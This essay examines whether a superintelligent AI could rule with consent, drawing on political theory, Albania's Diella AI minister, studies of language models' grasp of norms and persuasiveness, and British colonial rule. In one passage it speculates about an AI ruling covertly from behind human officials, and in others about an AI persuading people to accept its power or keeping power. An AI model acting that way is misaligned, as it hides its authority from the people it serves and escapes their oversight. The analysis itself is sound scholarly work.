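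Rost thinks theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. To see what happens without that assumption, he imagines a superintelligent AI that has limited powers, such as checking whether states comply with treaties, and that human institutions can suspend or dissolve. He assumes it tries to do its job. He assesses it on six counts, including accountability and whether people can correct it or shut it down, and finds structural failures on four. Better institutions might fix two of these failures, but he thinks the other two need new political theory.

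One of those two is about public reason, the idea that citizens should be able to assess the justification for the power that others hold over them. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that no human could follow even if all of it were visible. He expects the second kind from a superintelligence, because its advantage would come from thinking in ways that people can't.

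This may be too pessimistic. Mathematicians sometimes need only an afternoon to check a proof that took years to find. An AI might likewise find policies by methods nobody could follow, then defend them with reasons anyone could understand. Rost replies that an AI limited to human reasoning would lose its advantage. It would surely lose some of that advantage, but perhaps not all.

Rost's other difficult case comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that a person is unfree whenever someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that never happens. A slave with a kind master, for example, is still unfree. On this account, a wise and gentle AI would dominate its subjects unless they could effectively control it, however well it knew them. Rost concedes that human institutions such as the European Commission don't fully meet this standard, but states, courts and voters can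 at least follow what the Commission is doing well enough to oppose it.

Rost thinks the most promising defence of an AI ruler comes from Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its orders than by deciding for themselves. They needn't understand its reasoning as long as they can judge its record. A superintelligence might make its record impossible to judge by changing so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it. It might also be the only one able to judge whether the measures of success were any good.

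Another argument is that there isn't always a right answer for the AI to find. Suppose the government could spend the household tax on roads, spend it on clinics, or return it, and three equal groups of voters rank these options differently.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | Roads | Clinics | Refund |
| Parents | Clinics | Refund | Roads |
| Traders | Refund | Roads | Clinics |

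If two groups out of three prefer roads to clinics, two prefer clinics to a refund, and two prefer a refund to roads, then a majority would rather have something else whatever the AI chooses. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this difficulty is general. With three or more options, no method of combining everyone's rankings into one can satisfy a short list of conditions that most people would consider reasonable.

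An AI that knew every voter's ranking would still have to choose a method for combining the rankings. It might also measure how strongly people feel, but it would then have to decide how to weigh a parent's worry against a trader's annoyance. Human governments have the same problem and manage imperfectly, so it doesn't disqualify an AI in particular. But it weakens the argument that an AI should rule because it knows best, since even all the relevant knowledge wouldn't settle the choice.

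### Diella, Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system named Diella would join his government as a minister. Earlier attempts to give AI systems political office had achieved little. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* begins with a 2017 petition to put Alisa, a Russian virtual assistant, on the presidential ballot, but the organiser apparently never followed it with an actual candidacy.

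Diella had already been helping people use Albania's online state services since January 2025. The government counted 972,000 interactions by September, a figure repeated in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. Albania's National Agency for the Information Society had developed Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026).

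Rama promised much more than this. IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* reports that he told his party that decisions on public tenders would pass from the ministries to Diella, and that tendering would become "100% incorruptible". He argued nearly the opposite of the view that a ruler must belong to the society it governs. In an interview quoted in Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), he called Albania a country of cousins, where it is hard to deal with everyone fairly, and said that technology has no friends and doesn't accept coffee. But an AI would have to know a good deal about Albanian family ties to recognise a tender rigged in favour of somebody's cousin.

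The president's decree, however, did not list Diella among the members of the cabinet and made Rama responsible for its creation and operation, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). The constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that Diella had made any real decisions.

The government had designed Diella's avatar to look Albanian, with traditional dress and the face and voice of Anila Bisha, a popular actor. On 18 September Rama played parliament a message in which the avatar asked to be judged by its function and not its origin. Opposition members banged on their desks and walked out. They also disputed the result of the last election, so they may have been protesting against Rama as much as against Diella. Bisha later sued for €1 million, saying she had agreed to lend her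 likeness only to the online assistant. The government denied misusing it. Ta Nea reported that a court in Tirana declined to suspend Diella but let Bisha's case go ahead.

Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the idea. In Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister*, the French researcher Jean-Gabriel Ganascia feared that a machine with the supposedly right answer would end deliberation and leave no one accountable. A commentary in European Western Balkans (2025) warned instead that people would still be in control, and that patronage networks would operate more efficiently behind a modern façade.

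Events have given some support to the second worry. Prosecutors accuse senior officials of the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Its director and deputy director face charges. The tenders did not include Diella's own development, but even an AI that can't take bribes has to rely on people who might.

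On 8 October 2026 the Constitutional Court rejected a request by 39 opposition deputies to strike down the parts of the decrees that mention Diella. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) summarises the reasoning, which the court published a month later. The judges held that Diella is a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, and that the decrees had not made it a minister. They also held that using a technology cannot create or transfer a public power, and that the official or body holding the power remains accountable for its use of AI. According to the news report *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional. So Diella has not acquired Weber's third kind of authority and is, in law, a tool that the prime minister may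 use.

Rama has also retreated from his first plan. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that when he announced a second system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella, he said anyone with doubts would be able to check the process by hand, "contrary to what was said at the beginning". Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* describes his new plan, under which AI would analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella would manage a file on each business. Diella has apparently never decided a tender, so Albanians have not yet had to accept or refuse its authority. The case mainly shows how quickly a government that promised rule by AI, even in one narrow field, returned to human responsibility and human checks.

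### How an AI might win acceptance

Someone who thinks knowledge is the obstacle could reply that gaining acceptance is just another skill. An AI that understood a people would know whom to consult before announcing a tax and which ceremonies a new ruler must not skip. Experiments with present systems suggest that it might also be very persuasive.

Knowing the culture would help an AI gain acceptance, but only up to a point. Diella's costume drew on cultural knowledge, though crudely, and did not impress the opposition. A better-informed AI would have avoided that mistake, but people might still have rejected it for not being human, whatever it wore or said. It could try to change their idea of what a ruler must be, but people may keep that idea, like an old founding myth, for as long as their neighbours do.

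People may come to accept government by an AI more through habit than persuasion. David Hume observed in 1748 that nearly all governments began in conquest or usurpation, and that people came to consent to them as they grew used to them. Children who had only ever known an AI tax collector might not find it odd. Rama seems to hope for a similar but faster change. He expects bidders who lose tenders to want to check every page at first, and to be convinced in time that they deserved to lose.

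Services that work could speed this up. Rama says Albania already provides 95 per cent of its public services online, according to 24 Orë's *Rama*. But people who are happy to get a birth certificate from a machine have not agreed to let it tax them. They use the service because it gives them something they want. They would show that they accept its authority only if it refused them something and they put up with it.

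An AI could also avoid the problem by ruling from behind human officials. People would go on obeying the mayor, who would sign whatever the AI drafted. The Albanian court's ruling would in a way protect this arrangement, since the mayor would remain accountable for every decision, however little he had to do with it. But people would be consenting to the mayor's rule, and they might withdraw that consent if they found out that the AI was in charge. The AI would then need either acceptance of its own or enough force to rule without it.

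Acceptance therefore seems to be a separate condition for governing with consent, since a ruler can have either knowledge or acceptance without the other. When Louis XIV became king of France at four, most of his subjects accepted him as their rightful king, though he knew almost nothing about them and others had to govern for him. The Canadian government had knowledge without acceptance in Quebec. Understanding a culture is one of the best ways to win acceptance, because people judge by their own standards whether a ruler treats them fairly, but it cannot guarantee it. Acceptance may in turn make ignorance less harmful, because people who think a ruler has the right to rule are more likely to forgive its early mistakes and tell it what it did wrong.

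## What tests of AI systems show about their grasp of norms

Collins wanted skilled judges to question machines at length to test whether reading can replace growing up in a society. Researchers have given language models shorter, more specialised tests. The models predict very well what Americans consider acceptable, but they often fail to act on what they know about a person's background, and they are poor at working out an unfamiliar rule from how a group treats them. They are also better than expert humans at changing people's minds in written conversation, although this seems to take less cultural knowledge than one might expect.

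### Predicting what people consider acceptable

People rarely write down everyday norms, so a model's predictions about them give some idea of how much a reader can pick up indirectly. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours, such as singing, flirting and chewing gum, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a job interview and a church, to make 555 scenarios. In the United States, 555 people each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario received about 40 ratings.

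Strimling and colleagues asked GPT-4.5, a model from OpenAI, to estimate the average rating for each scenario. Its estimates accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the averages and were off by 0.68 points on average. Each of the 555 participants gave ratings that were further off on average. Three later models did almost as well as GPT-4.5. When the researchers rounded the estimates to whole numbers to match the participants' scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer to the averages than 98.7 per cent of the participants, GPT-5 closer than 97.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 closer than 96.0 per cent.

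The comparison favors the models because they had an easier task. The models estimated what people would say on average, while the participants gave their own opinions. Suppose five people rate bringing a dog on a bus at 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9. The average is 6, and their ratings differ from it by an average of 1.6 points. All five might have known that the average would be about 6. A model that answers 6 would be closer to the average than four of them, even if it knew no more than they did.

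Strimling and colleagues reply that when people rate manners, they are mostly reporting what they think the shared standard is. This is partly true, but a woman who is afraid of dogs may rate their presence harshly even though she knows her neighbours don't mind them. Strimling and colleagues agree that a future study should give people and models the same task. Until someone does that, the result shows that GPT-4.5 knows American norms well, but not that it knows them better than Americans do. Its average error of 0.68 points is small, and some of that must be due to chance in the averages themselves.

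Some of the errors were large. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.73, while the participants' average was 6.43. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the participants had hymns and scripture in mind, whereas the model's estimate fitted someone reading privately during the service. All four models rated mumbling at the cinema too low, perhaps because "mumbling" is usually a criticism, even though it may be the most polite way to talk during a film. They also rated kissing at the cinema too high, by between 1.5 and 3 points, possibly because novels and films often show such kisses but rarely show other viewers objecting.

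When one model's estimate for a scenario was too high, the others' tended to be too high as well. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. A government that checked one model's advice by asking another would therefore miss some mistakes.

An average also doesn't show how much people disagree. If half of a town rates a practice at 0 and the other half at 9, the average is 4.5, the same as if everyone were mildly unsure. A ruler would want to know whether the town was divided, because people in a divided town are much more likely to fight over the practice. The models also estimated only how people judge behaviour, not what people think their neighbours would say, which on Bicchieri's account is part of what keeps a norm going.

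Even so, these results count against a strict form of the participation view, on which nobody could know such things without living among people. Language models have never lived among people. A defender of the view could point out that developers also trained these models on human feedback, which Collins regards as a late and inferior kind of socialisation. But the people who gave the feedback probably said little about behaviour such as doing jigsaw puzzles in lifts.

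### Other societies and smaller groups

Americans have written a great deal about their own manners, so the United States is an easy case for a machine that learns from text. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) extends the test to other societies, using the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours in each of 10 situations. The models underestimated how much norms differ between societies and got some of the differences wrong.

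A model can make this mistake and still look accurate in each society separately. Suppose people rate the acceptability of eating on a bus at 3 in one country and 6 in another, and people in both rate a fight in a place of worship close to 0. A model that answers 4.5 and 0 for both countries is never off by more than about 1.5 points. It correctly rates fighting as worse than eating, but almost anyone could guess that. Its answers don't show which country disapproves more of eating on a bus, and an AI that relied on them to govern both countries would give them the same rule.

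The tests provide much less evidence about groups smaller than a country. In *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, Bagheri Nezhad (2026) reviews more than 50 papers and finds that researchers usually use a country or a language as a proxy for culture. One of those papers surveyed 105 tests of cultural alignment and found that they concentrated on majority populations and dominant languages and covered minorities and subcultures much less. Good scores on such tests don't show that a model knows the norms of a small group, such as what farmers in one valley expect of a tax collector.

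Fluency in the local language is not a reliable sign that a model understands local norms. Bagheri Nezhad cites research in which models' ability in several languages did not reliably predict how well they matched the values of the people who speak them. Many tests in other languages are also translated from English and can carry over American assumptions about what everyone knows, so a model might do well on a test in Danish without knowing much about Denmark.

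### Acting on what they know

Language models quite often fail to connect a norm with the facts that make it apply, even when they have information about both. A tax official would make this sort of mistake if he knew that a household was in mourning and that nobody should ask such a household for money, but sent the bill without connecting the two.

Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested whether chatbots adapt their answers to a user's culture. They used units of measurement because each country has a right answer. They wrote CAPRI, a set of almost 5,000 conversations between a chatbot and users from ten countries. In one example, the user mentions buying something from Fnac.com, a French shop, and later asks what temperature a thermometer in a picture shows. The user is probably French, so the chatbot should answer in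 Celsius, whereas it should give an American the temperature in Fahrenheit.

With one clue of this kind, the best models could name the user's country about 80 per cent of the time when asked, and with two clues they were almost always right. They also knew which units each country uses, but they chose the right unit much less often than they named the right country. Without any clues, they usually guessed the United States if they guessed a country at all, yet they mostly gave measurements in metric units, which Americans don't generally use.

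The models did better when they reasoned before answering, and best when Miao and colleagues told them to work out the user's background first. With that instruction, they got the unit right about as often as they identified the country. Larger models also had a smaller gap between these two rates.

One added instruction largely removed the problem, which suggests that it is not very deep. But whoever wrote the instruction already knew that the user's country was the relevant fact. An AI tax office would need a more general instruction, such as one to consider whether anything about a household should change how the office treats it. Dreyfus would have said that deciding which facts matter is the difficult part.

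Units are also much simpler than norms, because everyone in France uses Celsius, while people in any country differ over how strictly to keep a custom. The conversations were in English. The models were mostly small or medium-sized, so the best models of the time might have done better.

*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) addressed norms more directly. It used 60 imaginary people with ties to six cultures (Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese). Each person held some of the culture's values and rejected others, at random, so two people with Afghan ties could behave differently. For example, the paper links an Afghan norm of hesitating to ask a doctor questions to two values, respect for authority and a wish for harmony. Someone who held both values followed the norm, someone who held neither avoided it, and someone who held only one was neutral.

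Each of these people had 18 conversations with a chatbot, in which they revealed habits such as deferring to older relatives, without naming their culture. The researchers then gave a model the conversations and 52 real health questions from internet forums, and checked whether its answers suited the person. A suitable answer for someone who defers to older relatives might suggest talking to them before choosing a treatment.

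The table gives the results for GPT-5.2, which adapted to these people best overall of the five models. Each figure is the percentage of norms for which its answers did what the person would have wanted.

| What GPT-5.2 had to go on | Norms the person followed | Norms the person avoided |
|---|---|---|
| The health question only | 3.5% | 47.3% |
| The earlier conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% |
| The conversations, with an instruction to reason about cultural clues | 10.3% | 52.5% |
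| A direct statement of which norms the person followed or avoided | 22.2% | 50.9% |

The results in the right-hand column are much better than those in the middle one, but they are weak evidence of the model's skill, because it did nearly as well when it had no information about the person. Its ordinary advice leaves out Afghan or Nepali customs, which suits people who don't want them. Varadarajan and colleagues call this tendency a Western default. The answers were worst for the Afghan characters.

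Even when GPT-5.2 had a list of the norms that people followed, it accommodated only about a fifth of them, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the model prioritised medical content, or treated some of the customs as irrelevant to the question. The scoring was also rough. GPT-5.2 did the marking, and it agreed with two human annotators only 64 and 62 per cent of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 74 per cent of the time. A model had also written the conversations, so nobody knows whether real Afghan or Nepali patients would have been as dissatisfied with the answers as the scores imply.

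### Explaining a custom

A ruler would sometimes need to understand why people object to a policy, for example to find an alternative they would accept. In *CURE*, Vo and Koyejo (2026) tested whether models that judge a situation correctly also understand it. They gave ten models four sets of situations involving norms from many countries. In one version, the models only judged whether a behaviour was acceptable. In the other, they also explained their judgement in two to four sentences, and GPT-5 scored the explanations from 0 to 1.

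On one set, the models scored between 0.40 and 0.55 for covering the essential parts of the norm. They often gave the right verdict but left out much of the reason for it. On another set, which Vo and Koyejo built around particular ethnic groups, religions and regions, the models scored between 0.39 and 0.58 for explaining the group's own norm instead of giving a generality. They scored higher for explaining what a symbol meant, reaching up to 0.79.

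A score of 0.5 is hard to judge without knowing how local people would do, since much of their own knowledge is tacit. But an outsider can't rely on habit as they do, so a model that gives the right verdict for the wrong reason is likely to misjudge new cases. Explaining may also help the models judge. They averaged 0.74 when they had to explain their verdicts and 0.67 when they didn't, on a measure that weights rare and common verdicts equally. Vo and Koyejo had three people check 400 of the answers, and the scores GPT-5 gave mostly agreed with theirs.

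There may be more than one good explanation. In *From annotation to reasoning*, Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026) propose testing models on literature, where scholars can disagree with a reading and still recognise that it is well argued. They also want to know whether a model will defend a sound reading against criticism or drop it as soon as someone objects. An AI ruler that dropped its view of a custom whenever a petitioner disagreed would encourage more people to challenge its decisions.

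Models may show a weaker grasp of norms when carrying out tasks than when answering questions about manners. Bagheri Nezhad cites a test in which AI agents showed much less awareness of local norms when carrying out tasks on the web than in simpler settings. An AI that governed would, like the agents, have to attend to norms while doing many other things, such as meeting a budget.

### Learning a rule that nobody states

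The experiments so far concern norms that people have written about, but a ruler would also meet norms that nobody has described. Wynn and colleagues invented 48 norms to study how models learn unfamiliar ones. Some required a message to include a certain symbol or to have exactly three paragraphs. Others used made-up words, such as "plok" in place of "therefore". The norms were deliberately pointless, like the silly rules of real societies, and no model could have read about them beforehand.

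The test was a group discussion of difficult exam questions. Two established members, both copies of a small OpenAI model called GPT-5-nano, knew and always followed the norm. A newcomer, a still weaker Google model called Gemma-3 4B, did not know it. When the newcomer's message obeyed the norm, the others shared their reasoning, which helped it get the answer right. When the message broke the norm, they replied only "No response", without saying why. The newcomer mostly watched at first, then gradually took part more over the course of 50 questions.

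The simplest version of the newcomer had a record of its last ten discussions, including what the others had written and which of its own messages they had ignored. It hardly ever learned the norm, and it answered fewer than 30 per cent of the exam questions correctly. Using a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet, made little difference to how often the newcomer followed the norm.

Wynn and colleagues then added a separate component, which they call a normative module, to revise the newcomer's messages before it sent them. They tried four designs:

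- One rewrote each message to resemble the messages of the established members.
- Another first stated in words what the norm seemed to be, and then rewrote the message to fit.
- Another compared messages that the group had accepted with messages that it had ignored.
- The last kept notes on what each member seemed to believe and expect.

All four designs helped. The design that imitated the others was the most reliable and followed the norm about 61 per cent of the time. The design that stated the norm in words worked well only with a capable model. It followed the norm 63 per cent of the time with Gemma 4 31B, but only 12 per cent of the time with GPT-5-nano. Norms that required one small addition, such as a symbol, were the easiest. Norms that required a word to appear an exact number of times were among the hardest, though this may be because language models are bad at counting, not because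 they failed to notice the rule.

The failure with memory alone is weaker evidence of inability than it looks. The newcomer had instructions to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others would not engage, but none that mentioned a hidden norm. The modules had instructions either to look for one or to match the way the group talked, so part of the improvement may have come from the hint. A superintelligence would presumably know without a hint that societies have norms.

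Wynn and colleagues also gave the established members personal habits, such as adding a star or using the word "side", which had no effect on whether they would share their reasoning. The newcomer copied these too. In general, the better a version of the newcomer was at following the norm, the more of the irrelevant habits it picked up. When the true norm was to include a lightning bolt, one module's inferred rule also required a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish" in every message. The modules that took account of which messages the group had ignored copied somewhat less, but still a good deal.

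Copying a star has no downside, so the newcomer might have copied it just to be safe. The researchers therefore limited its messages to 200 words and gave the other members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. The newcomer could not copy these and still have room for an answer. In most versions it copied them anyway, and both its answers and its obedience to the norm got much worse. With Gemma 4 31B, the most successful model in the earlier tests, both measures fell by more than half. Children also copy pointless actions, but they do it less when they would lose something by it.

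The same mistake could be serious in a government. Suppose an AI studied the collectors in a peaceful district and noticed that they never called on households in mourning or on the chief's cousins. The villagers insist on the exemption for mourners but resent the one for the cousins. An AI that couldn't tell a norm from a habit would write both exemptions into law for the whole country.

The experiment was easier than real life in some ways, because the group had only one norm and its members always enforced it immediately. It was harder in others, because real norms usually relate to things a model has read about. Knowing how people mourn elsewhere could help a model guess what a particular village expects, but knowing English doesn't help with "plok". The members of the group were also all machines. Wynn and colleagues have shown that these models are bad at learning arbitrary rules from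 silence, but a person joining the same discussion might also have taken a while to think of the lightning bolt.

### Persuading people one at a time

If an AI could talk people into anything, it might matter less whether it understood their norms. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI for about 15 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

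The strongest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and could win up to £1,000. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more. Of the participants who had opposed a proposal at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human opponents.

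Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but this did not close the gap. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per reply and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. So the experiments don't suggest that it understood British people better than the debaters did. The reason it won may not matter to an AI ruler, which wouldn't have to limit the length or speed of its replies.

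But persuading individuals is different from governing them as a group. Suppose a district has 1,000 households, and each will pay a new tax only if it thinks the tax is fair and expects at least 600 households to pay. At first 400 think it is fair, and everyone knows this. The AI then talks privately to the others and convinces 300. Now 700 households think the tax is fair, which is enough to meet the threshold, but none will pay if each still believes that only about 400 think so.

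The AI could announce that it had convinced 300 households, but it would have an obvious reason to exaggerate, and people might not believe it until they saw their neighbours paying. Opponents could also dispute the announcement. In the experiments each participant heard from one persuader at a time, but a villager who had talked with the AI for 15 minutes might then spend the evening with a brother-in-law who argued against it.

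Agreeing with a policy is also easier than obeying a ruler. Nobody tried to persuade the participants that an AI had the right to tax them. They did not have to act on the proposals, and those who gave to charity gave to a cause many people already admired.

### What might carry over to a superintelligence

A current model's success is fairly strong evidence about a superintelligence, because a more capable system could presumably do the same. If GPT-4.5 could learn most everyday American norms from its training, that training contained the necessary information. A failure is weaker evidence, and how much it matters depends on its cause.

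Some failures are probably due to limited ability. Large models are better than small ones at adapting to a user's country and at recovering a hidden norm. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room almost five points below the average, while the three later models were all within about a point of it. These weaknesses may disappear long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

Other failures look more like habits left by training. Developers train chatbots to give advice that suits most users, so a model that reads a list of a patient's customs and then ignores them may be doing roughly what its training rewarded. An AI with a strong interest in keeping power, or in governing well, would have a reason to use what it knows about people's customs.

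The failures that could persist are those caused by missing information, as with a mourning custom that nobody has recorded or will explain. The models' weakness on differences between societies and on smaller groups may partly have this cause, but it could equally come from a tendency to fall back on what is most common in their training data. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

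| Ability | Best result | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting known norms | GPT-4.5 was 0.68 points off on a scale from 0 to 9, for the United States (Strimling and colleagues) | Whether models know how divided people are, and what people expect of each other |
| Applying known conventions | With an instruction to infer the user's country first, models chose the right unit about as often as they identified the country (Miao and colleagues) | Whether such an instruction works as well for norms, which vary within a country |
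| Accommodating norms that people only imply | About 10 per cent of the norms people followed, with an instruction to look for cultural clues (Varadarajan and colleagues) | Real people who can say whether the answer suited them |
| Explaining the norm of a particular group | A score of 0.58 out of 1 (Vo and Koyejo) | How well members of the group would explain it |
| Learning an unfamiliar norm | The best module design followed it about 61 per cent of the time (Wynn and colleagues) | Human groups, whose members disagree, make exceptions and hide their disapproval |
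| Persuading individuals | 4.6 points more than elite debaters (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Changing what a whole community expects, and getting people to obey |

An experiment could help show whether models misjudge a community's norms because they lack information or because they lack ability. Researchers could give a series of increasingly capable models everything ever written about one small community, then ask its members to judge the models' predictions about cases that had never come up before. If the errors kept shrinking as the models improved, that would give a good deal of support to the view that written text is enough. If the errors levelled off, then shrank again once the members began correcting the models, that would suggest that the members knew things that had never been written down.

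## What the record of foreign rulers shows

No AI has ever governed a country, but foreigners often have, and many of them knew little about the people they ruled. Their record is the nearest human test of whether an AI could govern people without first learning their culture. The cases below are British rule in south-eastern Nigeria and India, and the American attempts to remake Japan after 1945 and Afghanistan after 2001. The foreigners took power in all four places, but their success after that varied greatly, and their knowledge of the culture explains only part of the difference.

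### Warrant chiefs in south-eastern Nigeria

Britain governed Nigeria by what its officials called indirect rule. According to The National Archives' *Ogu Umunwanyi, Ekong Iban, Women's War*, this meant using the existing structures of authority under overall British control. The method suited the north, where emirs already had courts, tax collectors and subjects used to obeying them. But many Igbo and Ibibio communities in the south-east had no chiefs, and elders, village assemblies and women's associations shared authority.

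British officials in the south-east assumed that every community must have a chief of some sort. They wanted someone to give orders to, so they created chiefs by giving selected men warrants to sit on "native courts", which were supposed to apply traditional law. Chuku, in *Navigating the Colonial Terrain through Protest Movements*, notes that the south-western provinces had a different system, the Sole Native Authority. In the south-east, some of the men officials chose were already leaders, but many were opportunists whose power came entirely from the British. A few communities hid their real elders and put forward somebody they could spare. An officer who asked a village for its chief usually got a man, and he could not easily tell that the village had never had a chief.

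Any distant ruler has trouble controlling its agents, and the warrant system made this worse. A village leader who took bribes would once have lost his following, but a warrant chief who did so kept his court because only the British could remove him.

In 1928 the colonial government in Nigeria began to collect a direct tax from men, after counting them. That same year, according to British Online Archives' *The Women's War in Colonial Nigeria, 1929*, Igbo women led by Madam Chinwe petitioned officials about their political and economic grievances. Then the price of palm oil fell, and many women depended on it for their living. In November 1929 a warrant chief at Oloko sent a man to count people and livestock for a new register. He told a woman, Nwanyeruwa, to count hers, and she asked him whether anyone had counted his mother. Because the last count had led to a tax on men, she and her neighbours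 concluded that women would be taxed next.

The women responded with a customary punishment called "sitting on a man", in which they gathered at an offender's compound, danced, and sang about what he had done until he made amends. More than 10,000 women travelled to Oloko to protest, and the movement spread across the region. Afolabi found in *Tax and Women* that the movement targeted the native courts, the warrant chiefs and foreign businesses. Davies reports in *The Aba Women's Rebellion* that protesters destroyed ten of the courts. Colonial forces had suppressed the revolt by 10 January 1930, after killing about 55 people, nearly all of them women. The political scientist Judith Van Allen argued in 1972 that officials saw a riot, while the women thought they were using a recognised way to discipline men.

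The government held two inquiries. Davies calls the first, in January, haphazard. The second, the Aba Commission, began in March and heard 485 witnesses over 38 days, though only about 100 of them were women. It recommended punishing the leaders and reforming the system. In 1930 the British abolished the warrant chiefs, a system that several colonial administrators had condemned, according to the encyclopedia entry *Warrant Chiefs, Africa*. They set up tribunals that drew on older forms of village government, and some women gained seats on them. The British continued to tax men, and their rule lasted until 1960.

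This is good evidence that ignorance can ruin an administration, because the whole system rested on a mistake about who had authority. But better knowledge might not have prevented the revolt, since the palm oil price would still have fallen and people would still have disliked the tax. Some of the ignorance was avoidable, because women had petitioned officials a year earlier. The British could survive the mistake because they had soldiers.

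### British India

In the early twentieth century the Indian Civil Service, the corps of senior officials, had little more than a thousand members, most of them British. They directly governed provinces with well over 200 million people. A far larger number of Indian clerks, policemen and tax officials worked under them, and most of the soldiers were Indian too.

The British tried much harder to learn the culture in India than in Nigeria. From 1772 the East India Company's courts applied Hindu law to Hindus and Muslim law to Muslims in matters such as marriage and inheritance. Judges looked for this law in old texts and at first relied on Indian scholars to interpret it. Sir William Jones, a judge in Calcutta, learned Sanskrit partly because he didn't trust these scholars. The anthropologist Bernard Cohn argued that the British had mistaken the writings of a learned elite for the rules most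 people lived by. Custom had varied from place to place and could change with circumstances, but judges' precedents made the law more uniform and harder to change.

Cohn also studied the census, which sorted people by caste. In 1901 the census commissioner, Herbert Risley, tried to rank the castes by social standing, and groups all over India petitioned for a higher place. In *Castes of Mind* (2001), the historian Nicholas Dirks argued that British rule made caste the main way of describing Indian society, although people had also identified themselves in other ways, such as by sect, region and kin group. Other historians, such as Susan Bayly, give more weight to changes in caste that began before the British arrived. But if Cohn and Dirks are even partly right, the British ruled for generations with a distorted picture of their subjects, which became more accurate over time because people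 organised themselves to fit it.

A ruler can evidently keep order and collect revenue with such a picture, at least if local officials know better. But a blunder could be very dangerous. In 1857 Indian soldiers mutinied after a rumour that the new cartridges they had to bite open were greased with cow and pig fat. Historians disagree about whether the soldiers feared for their religion, wanted better pay and careers, or had planned a war of independence. The British needed more than a year to suppress the revolt, and many Indian princes helped them.

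Britain controlled those princes' defence and foreign policy but left them to run most of their internal affairs. In 1911 their states covered about 45 per cent of the territory and had 23 per cent of the people. Iyer (2010), in *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India*, asked whether districts the princes had ruled were better off after independence than districts the British had ruled directly. A simple comparison would mislead, because the British had tended to annex the better farmland.

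Iyer avoided this problem by using a policy of Lord Dalhousie, governor-general from 1848 to 1856. If a prince died without a natural heir, Dalhousie refused to recognise an adopted one and tried to annex the state. He was not ignorant of the custom, since earlier British administrators had often accepted adoptions. Whether a prince died without a son in those eight years was largely a matter of chance and had nothing to do with the quality of his land, so Iyer could use these deaths much as a medical researcher uses a coin toss to decide who gets a drug.

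Britain annexed 16 of the 20 modern districts (80 per cent) in the states where this happened, and 18 of the 161 districts (11 per cent) in the other remaining states. After allowing for geography, Iyer found that such a death raised the chance of direct rule by about 67 percentage points.

She then compared the share of villages with each of seven facilities, including schools, health centres and roads, in 1981 and 1991. On average, the share was 5.1 percentage points lower in districts whose prince had died without an heir. But the death had changed who ruled in only about two-thirds of cases, so the effect of direct rule itself must be larger. Dividing 5.1 by 0.67 puts it at roughly 7.5 points, when on average about 25 per cent of villages had a given facility. Directly ruled districts had 37 per cent fewer villages with a middle school and 46 per cent fewer with a good road. In the early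 1990s their poverty rates were nearly 40 per cent higher and their infant mortality was a third higher.

As a check, Iyer looked at princes who died without heirs after 1858, when Britain no longer annexed states for this reason. Those deaths made no significant difference to the average for the seven facilities, which suggests that annexation caused the damage. The main weakness is that only eight states had such a death under Dalhousie, and Britain kept four of them.

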